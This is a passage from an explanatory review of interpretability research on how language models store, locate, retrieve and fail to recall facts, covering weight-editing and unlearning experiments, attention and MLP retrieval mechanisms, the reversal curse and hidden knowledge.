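Here Σ⁺ = X⁺X⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ = X⁻X⁻ᵀ measure how large the two groups of inputs are along each direction, and † is the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even when the inputs have no component along some directions. In the simplest case, the two groups share the same principal directions. If the squared inputs along one of these directions add up to 9 for cats and 1 for other pictures, the formula assigns 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent, of the change along that direction to cats.

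The component will therefore have some effect on other pictures too. If those pictures use every direction even slightly, as they usually do, only W⁺ = 0 would have exactly zero effect on them.

In practice, Kwon and colleagues treat the initial weights as zero and use the trained matrix W in place of ΔW. They then need only the trained network and one pass through the data. But this version would also return a component for a network with random weights, so finding a component is not evidence of memory. To get that evidence, they have to remove the component and see what happens.

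The formula is also related to the natural gradient. Suppose we want to silence the layer's response to cats by reducing the sum of the squared entries of WX⁺, whose gradient is 2WΣ⁺. The natural gradient corrects this for curvature, making smaller changes in directions where they would alter the network's predictions most. K-FAC, a standard approximation, estimates a layer's curvature from two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. If all output directions are equally important, as Kwon and colleagues assume, the natural gradient is proportional to WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†. Subtracting the estimated engram is then one natural-gradient step towards forgetting cats. In ROME, C⁻¹ corrects the update in a similar way.

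### From image classifiers to a language model

In image classifiers, removing a component usually had the intended effect. Kwon and colleagues tested networks ranging from a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits to a vision transformer with 1,000 categories, from which they removed 20 at a time. Accuracy on the removed content fell to nearly zero, and accuracy on the rest barely changed. In a network with 100 classes, removing one class reduced accuracy on related classes by 0.80 percentage points on average and had almost no effect on unrelated ones. These results support the view that the removed components were necessary for that content and specific to it.

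They also compared a ten-class network, edited to remove one class, with a network retrained without that class. A score of 1 would mean that the two networks had the same accuracy on the removed class, on the other training images and on the test set. Two retrained networks scored 0.999 against each other. The edited network scored 0.930 when the whole component was subtracted and 0.984 when 60 per cent of it was, so the formula seems to have overestimated the trace in this case.

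The evidence for sufficiency is weaker. Kwon and colleagues strengthened features such as glasses in a network that reconstructs faces by adding more of the matching component, but the network had already learned about glasses.

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, and aimed to remove a tenth of that material. The score for word-for-word reproduction fell from 1 to 0.028, where 0 would match a model that had never trained on that tenth. The edited model scored 0.926 out of 1 for general usefulness. However, membership inference could still distinguish it from a model that had never seen the material. Its privacy score was 0.645, while the best method based on further training scored 0.955 but needs about 30 times as much computation.

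Using the actual difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning worked much worse, with a reproduction score of 0.617. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate because editing one layer changes the inputs to the next. The result casts some doubt on the claim to have found a trace, because whatever fine-tuning stored about the invented authors must be in that difference, yet the more successful formula ignores it. The researchers acknowledge that their method identifies the part of the trained network that serves a concept, which may not be the change that learning made.

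They also measured how large each component was relative to its matrix. The largest were in the query and key matrices, which control where attention heads copy information from, and in the gate matrices, which help control how strongly MLP units respond. Editing only these matrices scored 0.819 overall, the same as editing all the matrices, while editing only the others scored 0.238.

This seems to conflict with ROME, which changes facts through an MLP layer's second matrix. But Kwon and colleagues made stronger edits where the component was relatively larger, so the matrices they left out in the first test would have received the weakest edits anyway. Disrupting the query, key and gate matrices could also stop a model from retrieving a fact that other matrices still store.

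### Separating memorised content by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorised content as a whole instead of one memory at a time. They used K-FAC to find how sharply the loss curves along different directions in the weights.

Earlier research found that the loss on a memorised example tends to curve sharply, so a small change in the right weights can ruin the model's recall of it. But each memorised example depends on its own direction in weight space, so directions that matter to only a few memories should look flat when curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose the loss on one example out of 1,000 has a curvature of 100 along some direction, and the losses on the others have none. The average curvature along that direction is 0.1. If the loss on every example has a curvature of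 1 along a shared direction, the average there is 1, which is ten times as high.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They split each MLP matrix into components uᵢvⱼᵀ, where vⱼ is an input direction and uᵢ an output direction, and ranked the components by curvature. In two matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

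Before the edit, the model could continue all the test passages word for word. Afterwards, it could do so for only 3.4 per cent of those from its training data and 16.1 per cent of a separate set of historical quotations. With BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to switch off from examples of memorised text, the figures were 6.0 and 60.0 per cent. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler method, which removes the smallest singular components of the weight matrices without measuring curvature, did about as well on this model (3.0 and 17.5 per cent) but worse than the edit on the quotations in a model with 1 billion weights.

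An experiment with images gives clearer evidence that memorised and general content can be separated. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on pictures of which 10 per cent had random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. For these pictures, the edit reduced how often the model gave the memorised label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent and increased how often it gave the true one from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

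In the language model, the edit also damaged some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Questions about less popular subjects (PopQA), from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
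| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The model became worse at recalling facts but could still use most facts supplied in its input. Its accuracy changed little on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent of its original value on the chief executives of companies. This fits the idea that facts used in only a few contexts depend on directions that look flat on average, although the ranking by frequency was only approximate.

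The fall in arithmetic is harder to explain. In one problem about sheep, the edited model gave the same reasoning as the original and then calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. The original model may have memorised many sums, or it may have a precise method for arithmetic that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, so we shouldn't assume that everything they deleted was memorised data. Their edit tests whether the flat components are necessary for recitation in general, but it does not isolate the trace of any one passage.

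### Location when storage is distributed

A memory can be spread over a whole matrix and still be distinct from the others. In the earlier example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns stores 100,000 associations as a sum of outer products. Each association changes almost every entry, so no group of entries belongs to one fact. If we deleted half the columns, the right answer's score would fall from about 1 to about 0.5, but the highest wrong score should still be below 0.3. The matrix would usually return the right answer for every key, much as Lashley's rats could lose part of their cortex and still remember the maze. Subtracting the single outer product v₁u₁ᵀ would remove the first association and barely affect the rest. That memory's location is a direction in the space of possible weights, and we cannot read its size from any one entry.

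If a network stores copies of a memory in different layers, an experiment would have to remove all of them together to show that the set is necessary. ROME's success at many layers doesn't prove that such copies exist, because a strong new signal could override a weaker one.

If a network stores a memory as a map, there may be no separate component for each link. In a map of the four-node path a–b–c–d, b and c are linked by being close together. Moving b away from c to remove that link also changes b's distance from a and d, so an experimenter could locate the map but not that one link within it.

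## How a stored fact is retrieved while the model runs

To complete the prompt "Joe Montana plays the sport of" with "football", a model has to retrieve the fact from its weights, and attention heads have to move either the name or the fact to the final position, the word "of".

### Three steps from the name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed that models retrieve a fact in three steps. In the first, which they call enrichment, early MLP layers add information about Montana to the vector at the last token of his name. Attention heads then bring information about the relation, "plays the sport of", to the final position. In later layers, heads at that position use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched vector. They tested this account on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J,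 using about 1,200 facts per model that the model could complete correctly.

To study enrichment, the researchers took the vector at the last token of a name and multiplied it by the model's output matrix, as if the model were about to predict the next word there. For Joe Montana, the top tokens in layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Across many subjects, the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. For the average of the name's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL, the share was only 4.1 per cent, so most of this information must come from later parts of the network. This way of reading a vector is less reliable in early layers, which may exaggerate the rise.

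They then set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers to zero at that position. Doing this to the early layers of GPT-2 XL reduced the share of related tokens by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent. This is good evidence that the early MLP layers do most of the enriching. It also fits the causal tracing experiments, in which MLP outputs at the same token had large effects.

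Geva and colleagues tested when information reaches the final position by preventing that position from attending to chosen words over a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent, and the effect peaked in later layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to arrive before information about the subject, even when the relation comes after the subject in the prompt.

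The evidence for extraction is more mixed. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer had the answer as the top token in its output for only 68.2 per cent of the prompts. That figure fell to 30.2 per cent when the final position could not attend to the subject. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not just copying the most prominent attribute. Giving the heads a subject vector from an earlier layer cut the rate of extraction by up to half, so extraction seems to rely on enrichment.

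Attention heads, and not only MLP layers, may store some facts like Montana's sport. In 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked a token of the name to the answer.

### Adding up weak evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that many heads are far from selecting exactly the attribute that the prompt asks for. A head that did so could be enough by itself to retrieve the fact. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B. Because the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all the layers, they could estimate how much each head adds to the score of each possible next word, and how much of that comes from the subject or the relation.

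Some attention heads extract attributes of the subject regardless of the question. For example, one head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads attend to the relation and promote a whole class of answers, such as countries, for any subject. A third group does both, and the MLP layers at the final position also promote the class of answers. The correct answer gets the highest score because it is promoted both as an attribute of the subject and as a member of the class.

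The table shows how this could work for "The Colosseum is in the country of", with invented scores:

| Source of the score | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads attending to "Colosseum" | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Heads attending to "country" | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Neither group of heads gives Italy the highest score, but Italy has the highest total. If these were the only three possible words, the softmax function would give Italy a probability of 69 per cent. A small difference in scores can produce a confident answer, so the model can add something to the scores of wrong answers with little harm to its prediction.

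Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models learn several simple mechanisms more easily than one long one. They wrote a small set of facts by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Their preliminary results suggest that the heads attending to the relation depend more on the subject in larger models, so the division may be less clear in those models.

Models also seem to use additive retrieval for questions that include a date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined four open-weight models on facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. The year can affect the vector at the subject's last token, so enrichment can depend on the rest of the prompt as well as the name. Later heads then read out the fact for that year. The final position can also attend to the year directly, and its MLP layers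 then favour the answer that fits. For most questions, the models use both routes, and the two contributions add up.

### Retrieval at the name and at the end

Experiments that replace activations, such as causal tracing, can't show whether a layer retrieved a fact or only passed it on. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by replacing weights.

Researchers fine-tune a copy of a pretrained model on new, invented facts. They then run the pretrained model with the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the others. The original weights contain no information about the invented facts, so if the mixture can answer questions about them, the fine-tuned weights at the chosen positions must have supplied the facts. This is close to the sufficiency test for a memory trace, and the recipient, the pretrained model, can already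 process English.

The main dataset described 1,000 invented films with real actors, and the model had to name an actor's co-star. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the five most probable. They tested versions of Llama 3, Gemma 1.1, Pythia and GPT-2 XL. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the final token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them at every other position restored almost none.

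In some models and sentence patterns, using the fine-tuned weights at just one of the two positions was enough to retrieve the fact. If they act only at the name, they can enrich its vector, and the original weights can extract the answer later, as the three-step account predicts. But the fine-tuned weights could also work at the final token alone. In that case the original weights had processed the name and could not have added the new fact, so it must have been retrieved from the fine-tuned weights at the end of the prompt. Retrieval at the final token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so the older models that Geva and colleagues studied may have made enrichment look more necessary than it is.

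Nief and colleagues also looked for the weights that retrieve the fact at the final token. They compared two fine-tuned copies of a model, one trained on each pair of actors in both orders and the other in only one. The one-order copy had learned the task but, because of the reversal curse, could not name the co-star in the untrained direction. In Gemma and Llama, replacing its MLP layers and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the network with those from the other copy restored most of this ability. The rest of the attention mechanism seemed to need training on the task but not on the particular pair.

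Late MLP layers play a larger role in these results than in those of Geva and colleagues, who found that removing attention did more damage than removing MLP layers. But removing attention also prevents information from reaching the final position, so it can hurt recall even if the fact is stored elsewhere. The facts in the grafting experiments came from fine-tuning on repetitive text, and facts from pretraining may behave differently. When the researchers used Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films instead, the two positions together still restored almost all the performance, but each was weaker alone.

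### Testing the account on newer models

Later evidence supports the finding that the relation starts to control the answer at an earlier layer than the subject does. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights by moving the vector at the final position from one prompt to another. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France. A vector from a prompt about the language of France may change the answer from "Paris" to "French", and a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan may change it to "Tokyo". Moving the relation began to work reliably 10 to 16 layers earlier than moving the country did.

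The clearest test changes both the relation and the country at once. Agarwal moved the vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. When the vector was moved in the middle layers, the model usually answered "French", combining the language relation from the first prompt with the country from the second. In late layers it answered "Japanese", because the vector by then contained the specific answer. Information about the country was available much earlier, at the country's name, where replacing the vector in the early layers changed the answer 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The models tested are not much larger than GPT-J, and the prompts were all short sentences with a gap at the end.

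Researchers agree less about which layers retrieve the fact. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the expected effect in early MLP layers, but Qwen models, including one retrained by DeepSeek, showed larger effects in early attention layers. A follow-up test conflicted with this result, as holding those attention outputs at their corrupted values barely reduced the effect. When the researchers set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, attention again mattered more than the MLP layers. The evidence that Qwen models use a different mechanism is therefore suggestive, and the four models reported in most detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

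The word "enrichment" may also suggest a smoother process than the one models use. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave some layers the vectors for Bill Gates instead of Merkel and checked whether the model still answered "German". In their worked example, Merkel's vector could skip from the embeddings to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

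For most facts, several layers were necessary but many of the layers between them were not. The necessary processing usually finished in the early or middle layers, as the three-step account predicts. But when Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to continue into later layers, they found another set of layers that could do the same job for most facts. These backup paths were longer and deeper than the ones the model normally uses. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that an edit can work by changing a necessary step of the processing, regardless of where the fact is stored. That could explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between tracing and successful editing.

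### Combining two stored facts

A model can answer some questions by using one stored fact to find another. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it can retrieve "Texas" and use that to retrieve "Austin", or it may have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate "Texas" step in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

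Researchers approximated a model's MLP layers with a transcoder with 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features affect one another and the answer. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both methods at once.

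The graph describes an approximation of the model, so the team tested it by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model gave other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it give answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, the team replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento" although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A direct link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate result, at least for this prompt.

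It is less clear how often models do this. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model computes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show that information about Dallas was useful at the final position, but not why a head attended to Dallas.

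### Known and unknown names

Additive retrieval can produce an answer even when the model has no fact to retrieve. The words "plays the sport of" promote the names of sports for any subject, so the top prediction will usually be a sport. Outside a chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

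Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in chats. Features that respond to unfamiliar names strengthen this group. For well-known people such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress it, which lets the features for basketball determine the answer. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing similar features for Jordan sometimes led to answers such as "Hypothetical".

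This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. His name activated some of the known-entity features, though less strongly than Jordan's. Suppressing these features enough made the model decline to answer. The features therefore seem to measure familiarity with the person, which is only indirect evidence that the weights hold the particular fact.

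The explanation is incomplete, because other mechanisms must also help determine whether the model answers. Changes had to be large compared with the normal activations to affect the answer, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Information in the prompt can compete with parametric memory to determine the model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, when the model's stored answer is Gus Trikonis. Some attention heads can copy "David Nutter" from the prompt while other parts of the network promote "Gus Trikonis". If these contributions simply added up, the model would output the name with the stronger signal.

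The strength of a stored answer depends on how often the fact appeared in training (frequency) and whether the training data contained one version of it or several competing ones (consistency). *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* separates the two, estimating frequency from Wikipedia page views and consistency from how rarely people edit the matching Wikidata entry. Both factors affect how well a stored answer resists the prompt, and which matters more varies between subjects. The estimates are indirect, since neither counts how often the fact appeared in the model's training data.

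The right answer also depends on the question. "David Nutter" is correct if the user asks for an answer based on a document, and "Gus Trikonis" is correct if the user asks what the model has learned. A model that always used the same source would get one of these questions wrong.

Measuring how strongly a passage competes with stored knowledge requires separating that effect from uncertainty in the weights. Otherwise, a model that accepts a false passage could look easily persuaded when it had no stable answer to begin with. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a measure for each. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies without any conflicting text, and a "coherent persuasion score" estimates how far a passage shifts that meaning.

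Researchers have tried to find the parts of the network that settle conflicts between memory and the prompt. *MemoReason* (2026) cites work by Tighidet and colleagues showing that activations can predict which source a model will use. They also found "entropy neurons" that help suppress copying from the prompt, and switching these off changed the model's behaviour when the sources conflicted. Yu and colleagues had earlier identified attention heads that seemed to favour either memory or context. But according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work by Li and colleagues found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The effects of several interventions also did not always add up when they were combined. A head that favours the prompt in one experiment therefore can't be relied on to control the use of context in general.

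Training a model on information can make it worse at using that information from its prompt, even when the training text and the prompt agree. When Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their invented facts for two steps and also kept the text in its prompt, its accuracy fell from 100 to 52.7 per cent, then recovered to 84.7 per cent after 20 steps. Llama-3.2-1B instead scored 94.3 per cent after two steps and 19.3 per cent after 20. No false fact was competing with the right one, so the updates may have disrupted the model's ability to copy from its prompt. If so, a model that ignores its prompt after fine-tuning may not have a strong stored answer.

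## Why stored facts often fail to come out

A model may answer a question wrongly because its weights lack the fact, or because the question fails to retrieve a fact they hold. A missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, while a stored one calls for better retrieval. An accuracy score can't distinguish the two cases. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing each fact in several ways.

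### Encoding and knowledge

The researchers took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers probably include in training data. Their running example is that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each fact links a subject (Oasis) to an object that comes later in the text (the Boardwalk). A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject.

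Each fact has ten questions. Two test encoding, which is whether the model can reproduce the fact in a context like the one in the training text. The first gives the paragraph up to the object, typically about 100 words, and the model has to complete the sentence. The second gives the same context but ends with a direct question, because chat models don't always continue a text as expected. Four more questions, two direct and two reverse, test whether the model knows the fact without that context. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

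The model answers each question q eight times, and a second model marks the answers. The score is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

which ignores partial answers and refusals. A model has encoded a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four knowledge questions.

Thinking, in these experiments, is any reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers turned it off for the encoding questions, so that a model could not work out the answer in writing, and asked the knowledge questions both with and without it. A fact then has one of five profiles:

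- Encoding failure: the model can't complete the paragraph with "the Boardwalk", and it can't answer all four questions even with thinking.
- Recall failure: it completes the paragraph but fails at least one of the four questions, even with thinking.
- Direct recall: it completes the paragraph and answers all four questions without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it completes the paragraph but needs thinking to answer all four questions.
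- Inference without encoding: it can't complete the paragraph but answers all four questions with thinking. It may have reasoned that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk.

### Results for 13 models

The benchmark has 2,150 facts, and the researchers collected over four million answers from 13 models. The table shows five of them, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which both now have successors.

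| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

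Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95 per cent. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26 per cent of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and for GPT-5 the figure was about 34 per cent. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model has to pass only one of two questions to show encoding but all four to show knowledge. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74 per cent, but it passed all four for only about 65 per cent. If knowing a fact required only the direct questions, GPT-5 would still fail on about 17 per cent of encoded facts, down from about 35 per cent.

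Rare facts were much harder for models to recall than to encode. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Rewording the questions made no significant difference for any model, whereas Petroni and colleagues found that the sentence template mattered for BERT.

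In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encoded more facts and directly recalled a larger share of them, although the researchers conclude that making a model larger doesn't necessarily improve recall. The share rose from 6 per cent in the model with 1 billion weights to 24, 37 and 47 per cent in those with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Recall failures also became more common as the models grew, but the larger models had encoded far more facts that they could fail to recall.

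### Does completing the paragraph show storage?

A model given a hundred words of context might infer the answer instead of remembering it, in which case some apparent recall failures would be facts that the weights never held. This is a bigger problem for facts that are easier to guess, such as a place or a nationality, than for some names. One paragraph describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. Nothing in the paragraph would let a model work out that name.

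Calderon and colleagues had a model reject objects that were easy to guess, and they turned thinking off. But a model can still infer an answer without writing out its reasoning, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. Gemma 3 1B, given the same paragraphs, passed the encoding test for only 14 per cent of the facts, so the context does not give most answers away. GPT-5 is probably much better at guessing, though. A good control would be to test it on paragraphs about events after its training data ended, much as Cooper and colleagues tested models on new novels.

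Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded, but fewer than 20 per cent of those it had not. The encoding test must therefore measure something relevant to recall, but this doesn't prove that the facts were stored. An answer that is easy to guess from a paragraph may also be easy to infer by thinking.

The 95 to 98 per cent figure applies only to a favourable set of facts. The facts came from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which other websites often copy, and the researchers discarded any fact without a single clear answer in both directions. They warn that their findings may not generalise to other sources. In Li's tests on more obscure facts, accuracy kept rising with model size, as one would expect if many of those facts were missing from the smaller models. Li did not test encoding separately, so poor recall could also have contributed to the smaller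 models' lower accuracy.

### The reversal curse

Older models were already known to have difficulty with reverse questions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts that gave a person's name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 that gave the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the description came first in both training and testing, the largest model named the right person 96.7 per cent of the time. For facts it had learned with the name first, it never named the right person from the description, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

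Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79 per cent of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child in only 33 per cent of cases. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order appeared in the training data, so this is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem was specific to parametric memory.

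Models may fail at reversed questions because of their training objective. When a sentence begins with "Daphne Barrington" and then names the film, the model learns to predict the film from the name. It never has to predict the name from the film, because the name comes first. The updates therefore link vectors computed from the name to the film, but not the reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer, in which the part of the weight matrix needed for reverse questions stays at exactly zero. Noroozizadeh and colleagues likewise had to train on links in both directions for their large graphs.

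Changing the training objective or the data reduces the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0 per cent for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on reversed text as well as the original, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models had learned which relations were inverses, and that training on both orders almost closed the gap.

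A reverse question must also be fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, many films may have premiered at the same festival, so the question of which film premiered there has no single answer. Calderon and colleagues added details such as the director's name to make their reverse questions unambiguous.

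### Recognising an answer without producing it

In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

The result suggests that the fact is in the weights, but a link in one direction may be enough to explain it. If the options for the Boardwalk question include Oasis, the model can start from that name and use the link from Oasis to the club, without needing a link from the club to Oasis. Some wrong options may also be too easy to reject. One question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again.

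Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for a two-way association in models that had overcome the reversal curse. They trained BERT-large and Gemma 3 4B to fill in hidden parts of a sentence. BERT-large could then answer 86.4 per cent of reverse questions about invented celebrities, and Gemma 3 4B could answer 45 per cent. Accuracy fell to zero if the training never hid the names that the reverse questions asked for. The models' activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a linear classifier found no distinctive relationship between them. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the two directions as separate entries, although their test could have missed a more complex relationship.

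Activations can also show that a model has information about an answer it doesn't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They collected 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, added the right answer if it was missing, and measured

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

They ranked the answers by the probability that the model would generate them, by the probability that it would call them true, and by the score of a linear classifier applied to the model's activations. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave the wrong answer, "BMW", a probability of 0.761. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer placed the correct answer above the incorrect one in three of the eight pairs, while the classifier did so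 in all eight.

On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the classifier than with the best ranking based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B. For 7.2 per cent of the questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

Some of those successes could be luck. If a model gave only nine different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first a tenth of the time. A less likely explanation is that the classifier was just detecting answers the model tends to give. Its training examples of correct answers were the model's own top choices, which should have taught it to rank answers lower if the model never gives them. But the classifier worked on activations computed after the model had processed both the question and a candidate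 answer, so its success, like the multiple-choice results, shows that the model can help to recognise an answer once someone has supplied it.

A smaller hint may be enough to bring out a stored fact. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Random first tokens made every model less accurate. The hint corrected about two-thirds of errors when the model had ranked the right token second to fifth, but less than a third when it had ranked the token below 1,000th.

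The first token of an answer also narrows the options. Given the start of "Florence", a model that has stored nothing about Dante's birthplace could still guess the city. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with wrong ones that had the same answer type and had been equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, which suggests that they were using stored information as well as the hint. But without access to the right answer, the models rarely found the correct opening.

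### How thinking helps

A question like where Oasis played its first gig needs no chain of reasoning, so it is unclear why thinking should help a model answer it. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might produce more varied answers, making it more likely that one is right. It might also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it retrieve the fact itself.

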